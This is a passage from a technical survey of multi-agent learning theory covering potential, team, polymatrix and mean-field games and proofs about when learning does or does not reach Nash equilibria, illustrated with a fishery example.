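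| Step | p | q | Slope for agent 1 | Slope for agent 2 | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.016 | +0.009 | 0.324 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 | −0.006 | −0.012 | 0.326 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.024 | −0.022 | 0.329 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | −0.080 | −0.081 | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0.500 |

Agent 2 first moves towards heavy fishing, because agent 1 fishes heavily 80% of the time. After one step, both agents' probabilities of fishing heavily are below 0.73, and both then move towards permanent light fishing.

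If both agents start at 0.80 instead, they reach permanent heavy fishing in two steps, with a value of 0.333. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because if only one agent switched to light fishing, the shared value would fall to 0.30. Even agents with identical interests can therefore settle on an outcome a third worse than the best one. The convergence theorem guarantees that they reach an equilibrium, but the starting point determines which one.

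**How fast the agents converge.** For exact gradients, Leonardos and colleagues bound the number of steps by

16 n γ D² S A Φ_max / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²).

Here n is the number of agents, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions, and Φ_max the maximum of the potential. D measures how much more time play can spend in a state than the starting distribution gives it. For a game the size of the fishery, with D = 2, the bound is 640 million steps for an error of 2% of the payoff range. The example needed only four steps, so the bound can be far higher than necessary. It guarantees only that the agents are near an equilibrium at some step within that time, which may not be the last. If the agents must estimate their gradients from samples of play, the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁶ instead of 1/ε².

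High precision is probably infeasible in general. *Continuous local search* (CLS), a subclass of PPAD, consists of problems that one can solve by moving steadily downhill on a continuous function, though perhaps only after exponentially many steps. According to *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026), Ghosh and Hollender proved that finding a symmetric Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete even in a symmetric one-shot game between two players with identical payoffs. Gradient methods are fast when moderate error is acceptable, but each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the 1/ε² bound by 100.

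**When no potential exists.** If all agents receive the same reward at every state, their common value is a potential, as in the example. But a game can lack a potential even if each state, taken alone, is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states and two agents, A and B. In the first state, A earns 2 and B earns nothing, and in the second state the rewards are reversed. The agents' actions don't affect these rewards, so each state alone is trivially a potential game. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and play moves to the other state exactly when the choices differ. The agents therefore conflict only over which state comes next. In the first state, A wants the choices to match and B wants them to differ. No pure equilibrium exists, so there is no potential either.

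The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two typical conditions that rule out this problem. The first is that every state is a potential game and actions do not affect which state comes next. The second is that the next state does not depend on the current one, and each reward is the sum of a term for the state and a term for the actions. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) extends the approach to games with decoupled dynamics in which agents see only part of the state.

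A single developer can create a potential function by giving all its agents the same reward. When agents belong to different developers, a potential function is most plausible in congestion problems, where agents compete for roads or servers and each agent's delay depends only on how many others choose the same resource. Even then, a potential function may not exist if agents' current choices determine future capacity.

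### A team against an adversary

In an adversarial team game, several agents share one reward and a single adversary receives the negative of that reward. The teammates cannot coordinate their random choices. For example, two guards each choose one of two doors, an attacker picks a door, and the guards stop the attack only if both are there. They would succeed half the time with a secret shared coin, but only a quarter of the time with separate coins. They never succeed if both always stand at the left door and the attacker always chooses the right one, yet this is also an equilibrium because neither guard can help by moving alone. A team game therefore lacks the single value of a two-player zero-sum game. Finding the team's best equilibrium is NP-hard.

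Finding some equilibrium is easier. A team's guaranteed payoff from a set of strategies is what it gets against the adversary's best reply. The teammates can adjust their strategies to raise this payoff until no small change improves it. Those strategies then form an equilibrium with some mixture of the adversary's best replies. With two adversaries, the required mixture may be correlated, and agents that randomise independently cannot play it.

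*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows how the difficulty of finding an equilibrium in a one-shot game depends on the number of agents on each team. The problem is in P for one agent against one. For several against one, it is CLS-complete when the error must be exponentially small, and *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that two teammates are enough for this. For two against two, it is PPAD-complete even when the error is only polynomially small, which makes it as hard as in games with no special structure. Whether two against two is hard at a constant error remains open.

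These results partly extend to stochastic games. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, cite an efficient algorithm for finding approximate equilibria in the stochastic version with one adversary. But several natural learning rules fail to converge in one-shot two-against-two games, and Anagnostides and colleagues offer their hardness result as an explanation.

One company's defensive agents facing a single intruder might fit the tractable case, but only if the intruder's sole goal is to harm the team. The guarantee no longer holds if there is a second independent intruder.

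### Zero-sum games on networks

Some larger groups interact only in pairs. In a *polymatrix* game, the agents are the nodes of a network, each link is a two-player game, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs across its links. In a one-shot polymatrix game where all the agents' payoffs always add up to zero, any coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) becomes a Nash equilibrium if every agent randomises independently and plays each action as often as in the CCE. Researchers call this property equilibrium collapse.

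The proof uses the fact that an agent's payoff from a fixed action depends on how often each neighbor takes each action, not on how the neighbors' choices are correlated. Removing the correlation therefore doesn't change what any deviation earns. In the CCE, no agent can gain by deviating and the agents' payoffs sum to zero, so their best deviations earn at most zero in total. Under independent play, payoffs also sum to zero, and each agent's best action earns at least as much as its current mixture. The two totals must then be equal, so no agent can gain by deviating. Since linear programming finds a CCE, it also leads to a Nash equilibrium.

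Kalogiannis and Panageas extended this result to stochastic games in which a single agent, possibly a different one at each state, controls the transition to the next state. In these games, an algorithm can find a nonstationary coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time and then remove the correlation.

They also give a counterexample that shows why the single controller matters. Two agents can each take a prize of 1/20 at each of two steps, but if both take it at the same step, they move to a state where each loses 1/2. A third agent's payoff offsets theirs. A correlated plan lets exactly one of the two take the prize at each step, which gives each an expected payoff of 1/20. If they randomise independently with the same frequencies, both take the prize at the first step a quarter of the time, and each has an expected payoff of −13/160. Either agent would then do better by never taking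 the prize. Equilibrium collapse therefore fails here, though another kind of efficient algorithm might still exist.

Finding an equilibrium is hard on most networks when strategies cannot depend on time. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) proves that finding a stationary CCE to within some constant error is PPAD-hard if the network contains a triangle or a chain of four agents. The proof for the triangle starts from any two-agent turn-based game and adds a third agent that has no influence on play and receives the negative of the other two agents' total payoff, which makes the game zero-sum without making it easier to solve.

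The only connected networks without a triangle or a chain of four agents are stars, in which one central agent interacts with all the others and they interact only with it. If the central agent also controls the transitions, each state's table becomes a two-sided problem with a unique value, and Shapley's contraction argument works again. Park and colleagues proved that *fictitious play*, in which each agent best-responds to its running estimate of how the others have behaved, converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium in these games if play visits every state infinitely often.

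Park and colleagues acknowledge that the network structure may be fragile. With more than two agents, no two agents' actions may combine to change where play goes next. A fishery with many boats fails this condition if a heavy catch does more damage when it follows another. Auctions fail the condition on rewards, because whether a bid wins depends on all the other bids together. In markets, fees keep the traders' payoffs from adding up to zero. Counting the exchange as another agent brings the total back to zero, but two traders that deal with each other and with the exchange then form a triangle.

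### Turn-based games with local rewards

Jin and colleagues' tractable turn-based games, in which each agent earns rewards of one sign and only at the single state it controls, have a potential too, although it is hidden. With positive rewards, every agent wants play to return to its own state as often as possible. An agent's value then has the form

V_i = r_i(π_i) · E_i(π_−i) / D(π),

where r_i is its expected reward at its own state, E_i depends only on the other agents' strategies, and D is the same for everyone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the sum of all the log r_i minus log D is a potential for the logarithms of the agents' values. If agents take turns to make improvements of at least a minimum size, they reach an approximate pure equilibrium in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor.

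The original fishery, where each agent keeps its own catch, is not turn-based but has the same form:

V₁ = 0.1(1 + p) / (0.2 + 0.3p + 0.3q − 0.2pq).

When one agent improves its own payoff while the other's strategy stays fixed, the potential therefore rises, so improvements made one at a time cannot cycle. If both agents switch to a best response simultaneously, they can still swap actions forever.

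If agents may earn rewards at up to four states, the problem is PPAD-hard again. If the rewards stay local but some are positive and others negative, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. Jin and colleagues left open whether a randomised equilibrium is easy to find in that case. A chain of AI services that pass a job around, each earning a fee only while it holds the job, might meet the conditions. A bonus for the final result would violate them, because it would reward an agent for what happens at another agent's state.

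### Very large populations

A *mean-field game* replaces a large population of similar agents with one typical agent and a distribution μ, which gives the share of the population in each state. The typical agent's rewards and transitions depend on the other agents only through μ. An equilibrium is a strategy and a distribution μ such that the strategy is optimal given μ, and μ results when everyone uses the strategy. The size of the game's description does not grow with the number of agents.

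Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, asked how much an agent in a real population of N could gain by departing from the mean-field equilibrium. If a small change in the population does not grow between steps, the possible gain shrinks like 1/√N, so quadrupling N halves it. If such changes can grow, the mean-field approximation may be almost useless. In some H-step games, the possible gain stays proportional to H unless N is at least of order 2^H, which is about a billion for 30 steps. In some discounted games, the gain shrinks no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, halving that bound takes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many agents.

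Yardim and colleagues also proved that finding a mean-field equilibrium can be PPAD-complete, even when the population does not affect the transitions and affects rewards only linearly. In games with a fixed number of steps, the problem becomes tractable if the population does not affect the transitions and the rewards are *monotone*, which roughly means that an option becomes less attractive as more agents choose it. Fictitious play then converges in an idealised continuous-time version. For stationary equilibria, most of the algorithms that Yardim and colleagues survey add a reward for randomising, so they find an equilibrium of a slightly different game. Some also require differences between populations to die out over time.

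Mean-field methods assume that all agents face the same rules and have the same goals, which fits many copies of one AI model better than agents from many developers. But copies may also make the same mistake at the same time, and the 1/√N bound relies on independent random choices averaging out. Monotone rewards are plausible for drivers choosing a road but implausible for traders in a panic, when selling becomes more attractive as others sell.

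### When the structure holds only approximately

No real environment will match any of these classes exactly, but an approximate match is enough for an approximate guarantee. Suppose a developer analyses a structured model in which every agent's value is within δ of its true value, whatever strategies the agents use. An ε-Nash equilibrium of the model is then an (ε + 2δ)-Nash equilibrium of the real game, because the model's payoffs from staying and from deviating can each be off by up to δ. The model does not help with finding an equilibrium whose error is much below 2δ.

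Errors in the transitions can change values much more than errors in the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 in every reward changes the values by at most 0.01. If the model instead sends play to the wrong state with probability 0.01 at each step, the risk accumulates, and the values can change by up to 0.01γ / (1 − γ + 0.01γ). That is about 0.04 when γ is 0.8 but about 0.50, or half the payoff range, when γ is 0.99. Developers therefore need a more accurate model of how the environment responds to agents with longer horizons.

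Learning raises another difficulty, because the agents respond to their real payoffs rather than to the developer's model. Researchers study this using *Markov α-potential games*, in which, when one agent changes its strategy, the change in its payoff may differ from the change in the potential by up to α. Strategies that maximise the potential form an α-Nash equilibrium. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) develops learning algorithms for these games and applies them to congestion games.

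Suppose each agent in the company fishery is paid 90% on its half of the total catch and 10% on its own catch. The shared value is then a potential with α of about 0.012, so permanent light fishing is guaranteed to be at least a 0.012-Nash equilibrium. In some games of this kind, agents following their own gradients might not settle at such a point, because even a small mismatch can outweigh the potential's slope where it is nearly flat, and the agents may keep moving.

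## Proofs about when learning fails to reach a Nash equilibrium

Outside these structured games, learning agents may never settle, even if the game has only one Nash equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley published the classic example in 1964. Two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. Agent 1 earns 1 if the numbers match, and agent 2 earns 1 if its number is one higher than agent 1's, with 0 counting as one higher than 2. All other payoffs are 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses each number with probability 1/3 and earns 1/3 on average.

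Suppose that both agents use fictitious play. Each best-responds to how often the other has chosen each number so far, and keeps its current choice if there is a tie. If both start with 0, the first 74 rounds go as follows:

| Rounds | Agent 1 chooses | Agent 2 chooses | Length of run | Who earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Agent 1 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Agent 2 |
| 4–7 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Agent 1 |
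| 8–14 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Agent 2 |
| 15–26 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Agent 1 |
| 27–45 | 2 | 0 | 19 | Agent 2 |
| 46–74 | 0 | 0 | 29 | Agent 1 |

The agents then repeat the same six combinations. Each run is eventually about 47% longer than the one before, so the agents switch less and less often but never stop, and their frequencies never settle at one third. Agent 2, for example, chooses 1 in 63% of the first 184 rounds. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) credits Shapley with showing that fictitious play converges to this six-part cycle. The agents earn more in total in the cycle than in the equilibrium, because in each round one of them earns 1, giving a total of 1 per round compared with 2/3.

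### Learning without knowing the other agents' payoffs

The same is true of many other learning rules. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule *uncoupled* if the change in an agent's strategy can depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Fictitious play and independent policy gradient are both uncoupled. Agents from different developers would normally be uncoupled too, because each can observe what the others do but not what they were trained to maximise.

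Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time under which small displacements from the equilibrium die out at an exponential rate.

One version of the proof uses a three-agent game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. The agents form a ring. Each chooses heads or tails and wants to differ from the next agent. Agent i earns aᵢ if it chooses heads and the next agent chooses tails, 1 if it chooses tails and the next agent chooses heads, and 0 if they match. When every aᵢ is 1, the only equilibrium is for each agent to choose heads with probability 1/2.

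In equilibrium, each agent's probability depends on another agent's payoffs. Agent 3 wants to differ from agent 1, and it is indifferent between heads and tails only if agent 1 chooses heads with probability a₃/(1 + a₃). If a₃ rises to 1.04, the equilibrium moves to about (0.51, 0.50, 0.50). A rule that converges in this new game must leave agent 1 at 0.51 once play reaches that equilibrium. But agent 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave agent 1 at 0.51 in the original game, where convergence requires it to return to 0.50.

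The same is true of the other two agents, so an agent never corrects itself when it alone is slightly out of place. The matrix that describes the rule near the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. The sum of the diagonal gives the rate at which a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium grows or shrinks in volume. Since that rate is zero, the cloud cannot contract to a point as the theorem requires.

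This argument holds however clever the agents are and whatever they are trying to do. Earlier impossibility results had assumed that agents try to improve their payoffs, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell showed that the lack of information is enough to cause the failure. Knowing everyone's strategies and its own payoffs lets an agent confirm that it has no reason to leave an equilibrium, but does not guarantee that it will reach one.

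Uncoupled rules do converge in two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, where each agent's payoffs carry information about the other's. Some uncoupled rules also converge in every game to correlated equilibria, which are slightly more demanding than CCEs.

### Random search

Agents that can experiment at random and remember past rounds can do more. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) study agents that see everyone's actions after each round but know only their own payoffs. The goal is for play to settle permanently on a pure Nash equilibrium whenever the game has one.

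If the agents remember only the last round, no uncoupled rule that stays the same over time can guarantee that play settles at a Nash equilibrium. An agent that is best-responding must repeat its action, because the others may be best-responding too, which would mean play is already at an equilibrium. In some games, this requirement keeps the agents cycling without ever reaching the equilibrium.

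Remembering two rounds is enough for agents to reach an equilibrium. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it chooses at random. The agents eventually play an equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and then repeat it forever.

This amounts to exhaustive search, so it is slow. With ten agents, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, a round of random play hits the equilibrium with probability 1/1,024, and the agents need about a million rounds on average to hit it twice in a row. Twenty agents need about a trillion rounds.

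When a game has only mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell's agents need a longer memory and reach only approximate equilibria. Foster and Young instead designed a rule that keeps agents close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time, although the agents leave it infinitely often. Young's *trial-and-error learning* works even if each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. Johnston, Savery and colleagues explain in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2026) that it keeps play at a pure equilibrium for all but a chosen fraction of the time, in every game without ties that has a pure equilibrium. Babichenko proved that no rule using only this information can settle permanently in all these games.

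Johnston and colleagues also give a positive result for games drawn at random, with every ranking of the outcomes without ties equally likely. Under their rule, each agent either best-responds to the last round or, with some probability, repeats its previous action. If there are many more agents than actions per agent, this rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. However, about 37% of these random games have no pure equilibrium when there are many agents. They also expect convergence to take exponential time, and a real environment may look nothing like a randomly chosen game.

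### How much the agents would have to communicate

Random search is slow, and no uncoupled rule can be fast in every game. The proof uses *communication complexity*, the number of bits that parties must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the input and has unlimited time to compute. Here, each agent holds its own payoff table, and the agents must find an equilibrium together.

Conitzer and Sandholm noticed that agents can carry out any uncoupled rule by announcing their actions each round. If two agents have 1,000 actions each, one round of announcements takes about 20 bits. If finding an equilibrium requires at least a million bits of communication, an uncoupled rule needs at least 50,000 rounds to find one.

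Hart and Mansour proved that the number of bits grows exponentially with the number of agents, both for pure equilibria and for exact Nash equilibria. The second result is weaker than it sounds because writing down an exact equilibrium can itself take exponentially many bits. Approximate equilibria always have short descriptions, and Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that they are hard to find too. For some constant error ε and some constant c greater than zero:

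- two agents with N actions each must exchange at least N^c bits
- n agents with two actions each must exchange at least 2^(cn) bits, even if a small fraction of them may end up playing anything at all.

According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Göös and Rubinstein later raised the bound for two agents to almost N². Each agent's payoff table has N² entries, so in the worst case no uncoupled rule is much faster than reading out the whole table.

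The proof starts with the PPAD problem of following a line through an enormous graph to its end, but divides the information about the graph between the two agents. One agent has a long list of possible directions for each node, and the other knows which entry on each list is correct, so neither can follow the line alone. Babichenko and Rubinstein then construct a game in which each agent's payoffs depend only on that agent's share of the information, but every approximate equilibrium reveals the end of a line.

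Unlike the PPAD-hardness results, these bounds do not depend on any unproved assumption, and they hold even for agents with unlimited computing power. Sharing reward functions would help the agents, because learning would no longer be uncoupled, but they would still have to compute an equilibrium. The bounds do not cover large errors, because two agents can find an equilibrium with an error of about 0.38 of the payoff range by exchanging very few bits.

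*Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) treats exhaustive search as an implausible model of learning and reports that, despite much effort, researchers know of no plausible learning rule that always converges even to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

### A game where even full information is not enough

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues allow learning rules to use every agent's payoffs, but require them to be deterministic and continuous and to depend only on the current strategies. They prove that for some games, no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria, under a strict definition of convergence.

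The definition uses *chain recurrent* points, to which play can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Resting points and points on a cycle are chain recurrent. Charles Conley proved that play always approaches the set of chain recurrent points, so this set describes long-run behavior. Milionis and colleagues require it to be exactly the set of Nash equilibria. This rules out cycles elsewhere and requires every Nash equilibrium to be part of the long-run behavior.

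No rule meets this requirement in the following game, where each cell gives the payoffs of agent 1 and agent 2, and bold type marks the pure Nash equilibria:

| | Agent 2 plays D | Agent 2 plays E | Agent 2 plays F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
| Agent 1 plays B | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| Agent 1 plays C | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

When two bold cells share a row or column, one agent is indifferent between them and can mix the two actions in any proportion, so a line of equilibria connects the two cells. The six lines form a closed loop.

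If the loop attracted play from every starting point, the rule would continuously shrink the whole space of strategies onto it. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not, just as a drumskin can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. So play from some starting points must stay away from the loop.

The strict definition matters here because even in this game, the agents could pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it from wherever they start. This rule does not meet the definition only because it moves the agents away from all the other equilibria on the loop, so those equilibria are not part of its long-run behavior.

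Milionis and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ε-Nash equilibria, with ε up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. It applies to a range of games close to this one. Again, the long-run behavior must include every ε-Nash equilibrium, so a rule that brought the agents to a single good equilibrium would not meet this requirement. The theorem therefore does not show that learning agents must end up far from equilibrium.

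### Convergent rules that agents cannot compute

The game above is *degenerate*, meaning it depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost any small change to the payoffs would remove. Milionis and colleagues had already shown that every nondegenerate game has a convergent rule. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) use this result to argue that the real obstacle is computational, because convergent rules exist for these games but even a single step of the known ones is hard to compute.

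The paper describes two families of rules. A Type 1 rule picks one equilibrium and moves the agents straight towards it. A Type 2 rule relies on the fact that every nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. It divides the space of strategies into regions, assigns an equilibrium to each, and moves the agents towards the equilibrium of the region they are in. Near a boundary between regions, it adjusts the direction so that the rule stays continuous.

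Biggar and colleagues call a rule *locally tractable* if the agents can compute each step in polynomial time, no matter how many steps they need in total. They prove that locally tractable rules of several kinds would have unlikely consequences:

| Locally tractable rule | Consequence if it existed |
|---|---|
| Type 1, for all games | P = PPAD |
| Type 2, for all nondegenerate games | NP = RP |
| Any convergent rule with an easily computed measure of progress, for all games | PPAD = CLS |

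A single step of a Type 1 rule gives a line that passes through an equilibrium. With two agents, the equilibrium conditions on that line become quadratic inequalities in one unknown, which are easy to solve. One step would therefore be enough to find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, where a "yes" is always correct and a "no" is occasionally wrong. With a Type 2 rule, one could pick a random point, compute the next step and check whether an equilibrium lies in that direction. If the game has only one equilibrium, the step always points towards it. If it has several, the adjustments make the step point slightly to one side from almost every point. The test would therefore show whether an equilibrium is unique, which is NP-hard.

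The third, more general result concerns *Lyapunov functions*, measures of progress that move in one direction until the agents reach an equilibrium. If such a function were easy to compute, one could find an equilibrium by improving its value step by step. All of PPAD would then fall within CLS, its subclass of problems of this kind, but most researchers believe that CLS is smaller than PPAD.

Biggar and colleagues' *Impossibility Conjecture* does not assume a measure of progress. It states that if every game has a locally tractable rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium, then P = PPAD. The conjecture was still open in their 2026 paper. Simulating the agents is not enough to prove it, because the conjecture also covers rules that need exponentially many steps to converge, and simulating those would not give a fast algorithm.

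Biggar and colleagues also give a reason why the usual type of proof, a *black-box* proof, is unlikely to work. In such a proof, a prover would ask for the rule's next step from various points and use the answers to calculate an equilibrium. They imagine an adversary that answers each query with a tiny step towards actions with above-average payoffs. The prover could have calculated these steps without help, so if P ≠ PPAD, there are games in which they do not lead it to an equilibrium. After the last query, the adversary reveals a complete rule that matches its earlier answers and moves straight to an equilibrium from almost everywhere else. This rule converges, but its answers did not help the prover find an equilibrium. A proof of the conjecture would therefore probably have to examine how the rule computes its steps.

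The conjecture matters less in practice than in theory. It covers only deterministic rules, so it does not exclude random search, which is easy to carry out and reaches approximate equilibria. A developer also gains little from a rule that converges only after exponentially many steps.

### A learning rule that can run any program

Predicting the outcome of learning can be difficult even when the rule itself is simple. Under *replicator dynamics*, the probability xₛ that an agent plays action s changes at the rate

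dxₛ/dt = xₛ · (payoff from s − the agent's average payoff).

Actions that do better than average become more common. This is the continuous-time version of *multiplicative weights update*, a standard no-regret algorithm.

Replicator dynamics can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium even in matching pennies, where one agent wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If p and q are the agents' probabilities of choosing heads, the dynamics keep p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant. This product is 1/16 at the equilibrium, where p and q are both 1/2, and smaller everywhere else. Agents that start away from the equilibrium, each giving both actions positive probability, therefore circle it forever.

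In larger games, the path can be as complicated as any computation. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, construct a game where replicator dynamics can simulate every computer program. They do this in three steps:

1. They take a system of equations by Cardona and colleagues that moves a point around a 17-dimensional sphere. The starting position encodes a program and its input, and the point enters a particular region exactly when the program halts with a particular output.
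2. They extend the equations to the space around the sphere so that all paths approach it, and then shift the sphere until all its coordinates are positive.
3. They use a known change of variables to turn these equations into replicator dynamics for a payoff table. The two agents share the same table and the same starting strategy.

No algorithm can always determine whether the agents will enter a given region, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. This is true even when the game is fixed and only the starting strategies vary.

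Andrade and colleagues also conclude that it is undecidable in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, because this is a special case of asking whether play reaches a given set. But a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the regions in their construction represent the outputs of programs, not equilibria. Their proof therefore leaves the question about equilibria open. Their upper bound on the number of actions the game needs is also very large, about 10^17, although they expect the true minimum to be lower.

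The result is much weaker for real learning algorithms, which move in discrete steps. Multiplicative weights update follows replicator dynamics only approximately, and the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If k steps of computation are enough to determine whether a program halts, a small enough step size keeps the error under control. But no single step size is known to work for every program, and what a program does within k steps can be decided by running it. Andrade and colleagues leave open whether the discrete algorithm can simulate all programs.

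Random noise, which the proof does not cover, would probably break the construction in a similar way. The starting points for infinitely many inputs have to share a sphere of limited size, so some must be extremely close together, and any fixed amount of noise would make infinitely many of them impossible to tell apart. Agents that estimate their payoffs from samples always face some noise, so it is more suitable to ask how likely they are to enter the region, which an algorithm may be able to answer approximately. The undecidability proof for the ten-player game similarly depends on exactness.

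Learning can still be hard to predict when it has noise and discrete steps. Andrade and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds of multiplicative weights update on a game that imitates the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The algorithm kept the system's intricate behavior even with fairly large steps.

### Sink equilibria as a description of where learning goes

In 2019, Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested treating the long-run behavior of learning as the outcome of a game, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium. They proposed describing this behavior with the *sink equilibrium*, which Goemans and colleagues had introduced in 2005.

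A game can be drawn as a graph in which each point is a combination of the agents' actions, and an arrow runs from one combination to another whenever a single agent would gain by making that switch. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that can all be reached from one another along the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. Every game has at least one. In a game without ties, each pure Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single member. An algorithm can find all the sink equilibria in time almost linear in the size of the payoff table.

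The only sink equilibrium of Shapley's game is the cycle of six combinations. If the agents in the original fishery choose only once between light and heavy fishing, there are two sink equilibria, one where both fish lightly and one where both fish heavily. The mixed equilibrium, where each fishes heavily a fifth of the time, is not one of them.

Biggar and Shames proved that every *attractor* of replicator dynamics, meaning a smallest possible set that draws in all nearby strategies, contains at least one sink equilibrium. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one, but Biggar and Papadimitriou found counterexamples. One of them involves three agents that each choose 0 or 1. All three earn 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If they start at 0, 0, 0 and one agent switches, nobody wants to move again, so the arrows never lead to 1, 1, 1. But under replicator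 dynamics the agents all move at once. If each chooses 1 with the same small probability w, then w grows at the rate

w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The agents approach w = 1/2, and even the smallest push past that point takes them to 1, 1, 1. Biggar and Papadimitriou place these eight combinations inside a larger game, where 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 belong to different sink equilibria. Any attractor that contains 0, 0, 0 must also contain 1, 1, 1.

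They also found a condition, *pseudoconvexity*, under which sink equilibria exactly describe the attractors of a two-agent game. An algorithm can quickly check for this condition by looking at pairs of actions for each agent. Zero-sum games, potential games and Shapley's game all satisfy it.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the attractors of any game and determine which one the agents will approach from a given starting point. This is compatible with the undecidability result, because an attractor can be large, and we can know that play approaches it without knowing which parts play will visit. Biggar and Papadimitriou give a small game whose only attractor is uninformative because it is the entire strategy space, although agents that start with some chance of playing every action always end up in a smaller part of it. In games with many agents,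 where the full payoff table is too large to write down, even basic questions about sink equilibria are often PSPACE-complete.

For a two-agent game that satisfies pseudoconvexity, a developer could use sink equilibria to guarantee a range of outcomes instead of a resting point. Agents that start close enough to an attractor stay near it, and every strategy in the attractor mixes only combinations from the sink equilibrium. If each of those combinations gives an agent an acceptable payoff, that agent's expected payoff is acceptable throughout the attractor. Shapley's game would fail this test for any minimum payoff above zero, because at each point of the cycle one of the two agents earns nothing.

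## Proofs about what learning achieves without reaching a Nash equilibrium

Learning agents that never settle can still have low regret, and low regret is enough to make their average play a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Suppose that several agents play a one-shot game T times, and let xᵗ be the combination of strategies they use in round t. Agent i's regret is

Reg_i(T) = max_a Σ u_i(a, xᵗ_−i) − Σ u_i(xᵗ),

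where both sums run over the T rounds, u_i is the agent's expected payoff, a is one of its actions, and xᵗ_−i is what the other agents do in round t. Regret is therefore the extra amount that the agent would have earned from its best single action if the others had behaved exactly as they did.

Suppose that every agent's average regret, Reg_i(T)/T, is at most ε. Imagine a mediator that picks one of the T rounds at random and has every agent play as it did in that round. An agent that complies has an expected payoff of (1/T) Σ u_i(xᵗ). If it instead commits in advance to action a, its expected payoff is (1/T) Σ u_i(a, xᵗ_−i). The gain from committing is at most Reg_i(T)/T, which is at most ε, so the history of play is an ε-CCE. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, also note the converse, that if the history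 is an ε-CCE, then every agent's average regret is at most ε.

Low regret is easy to achieve in one-shot games. Multiplicative weights update gives each action a weight and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by e^(η × payoff), where η is a small step size. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret falls below ε after about ln(N)/ε² rounds, whatever the other agents do. For ε = 0.01, this takes about 69,000 rounds with 1,000 actions and twice as many with a million. The rule is uncoupled, so agents from different developers can use it without sharing their reward functions. No uncoupled rule can find even an approximate Nash equilibrium that quickly in every game.

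### What low regret leaves open

Suppose the two agents in the fishery choose once per season between light and heavy fishing. Each earns 0.50 if both fish lightly and 0.33 if both fish heavily. If they differ, the light fisher earns 0.20 and the heavy fisher 0.40. If both fish lightly in odd seasons and heavily in even ones, each earns 0.42 on average. Either agent would have earned 0.35 by always fishing lightly or 0.37 by always fishing heavily, so neither has any regret, although they switch every season forever. Replicator dynamics also has low regret, even in the game that Andrade and colleagues built to simulate every computer program.

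Regret also leaves out how the other agents would have reacted. If both agents fish heavily every season, neither has any regret, although each would be better off if both fished lightly.

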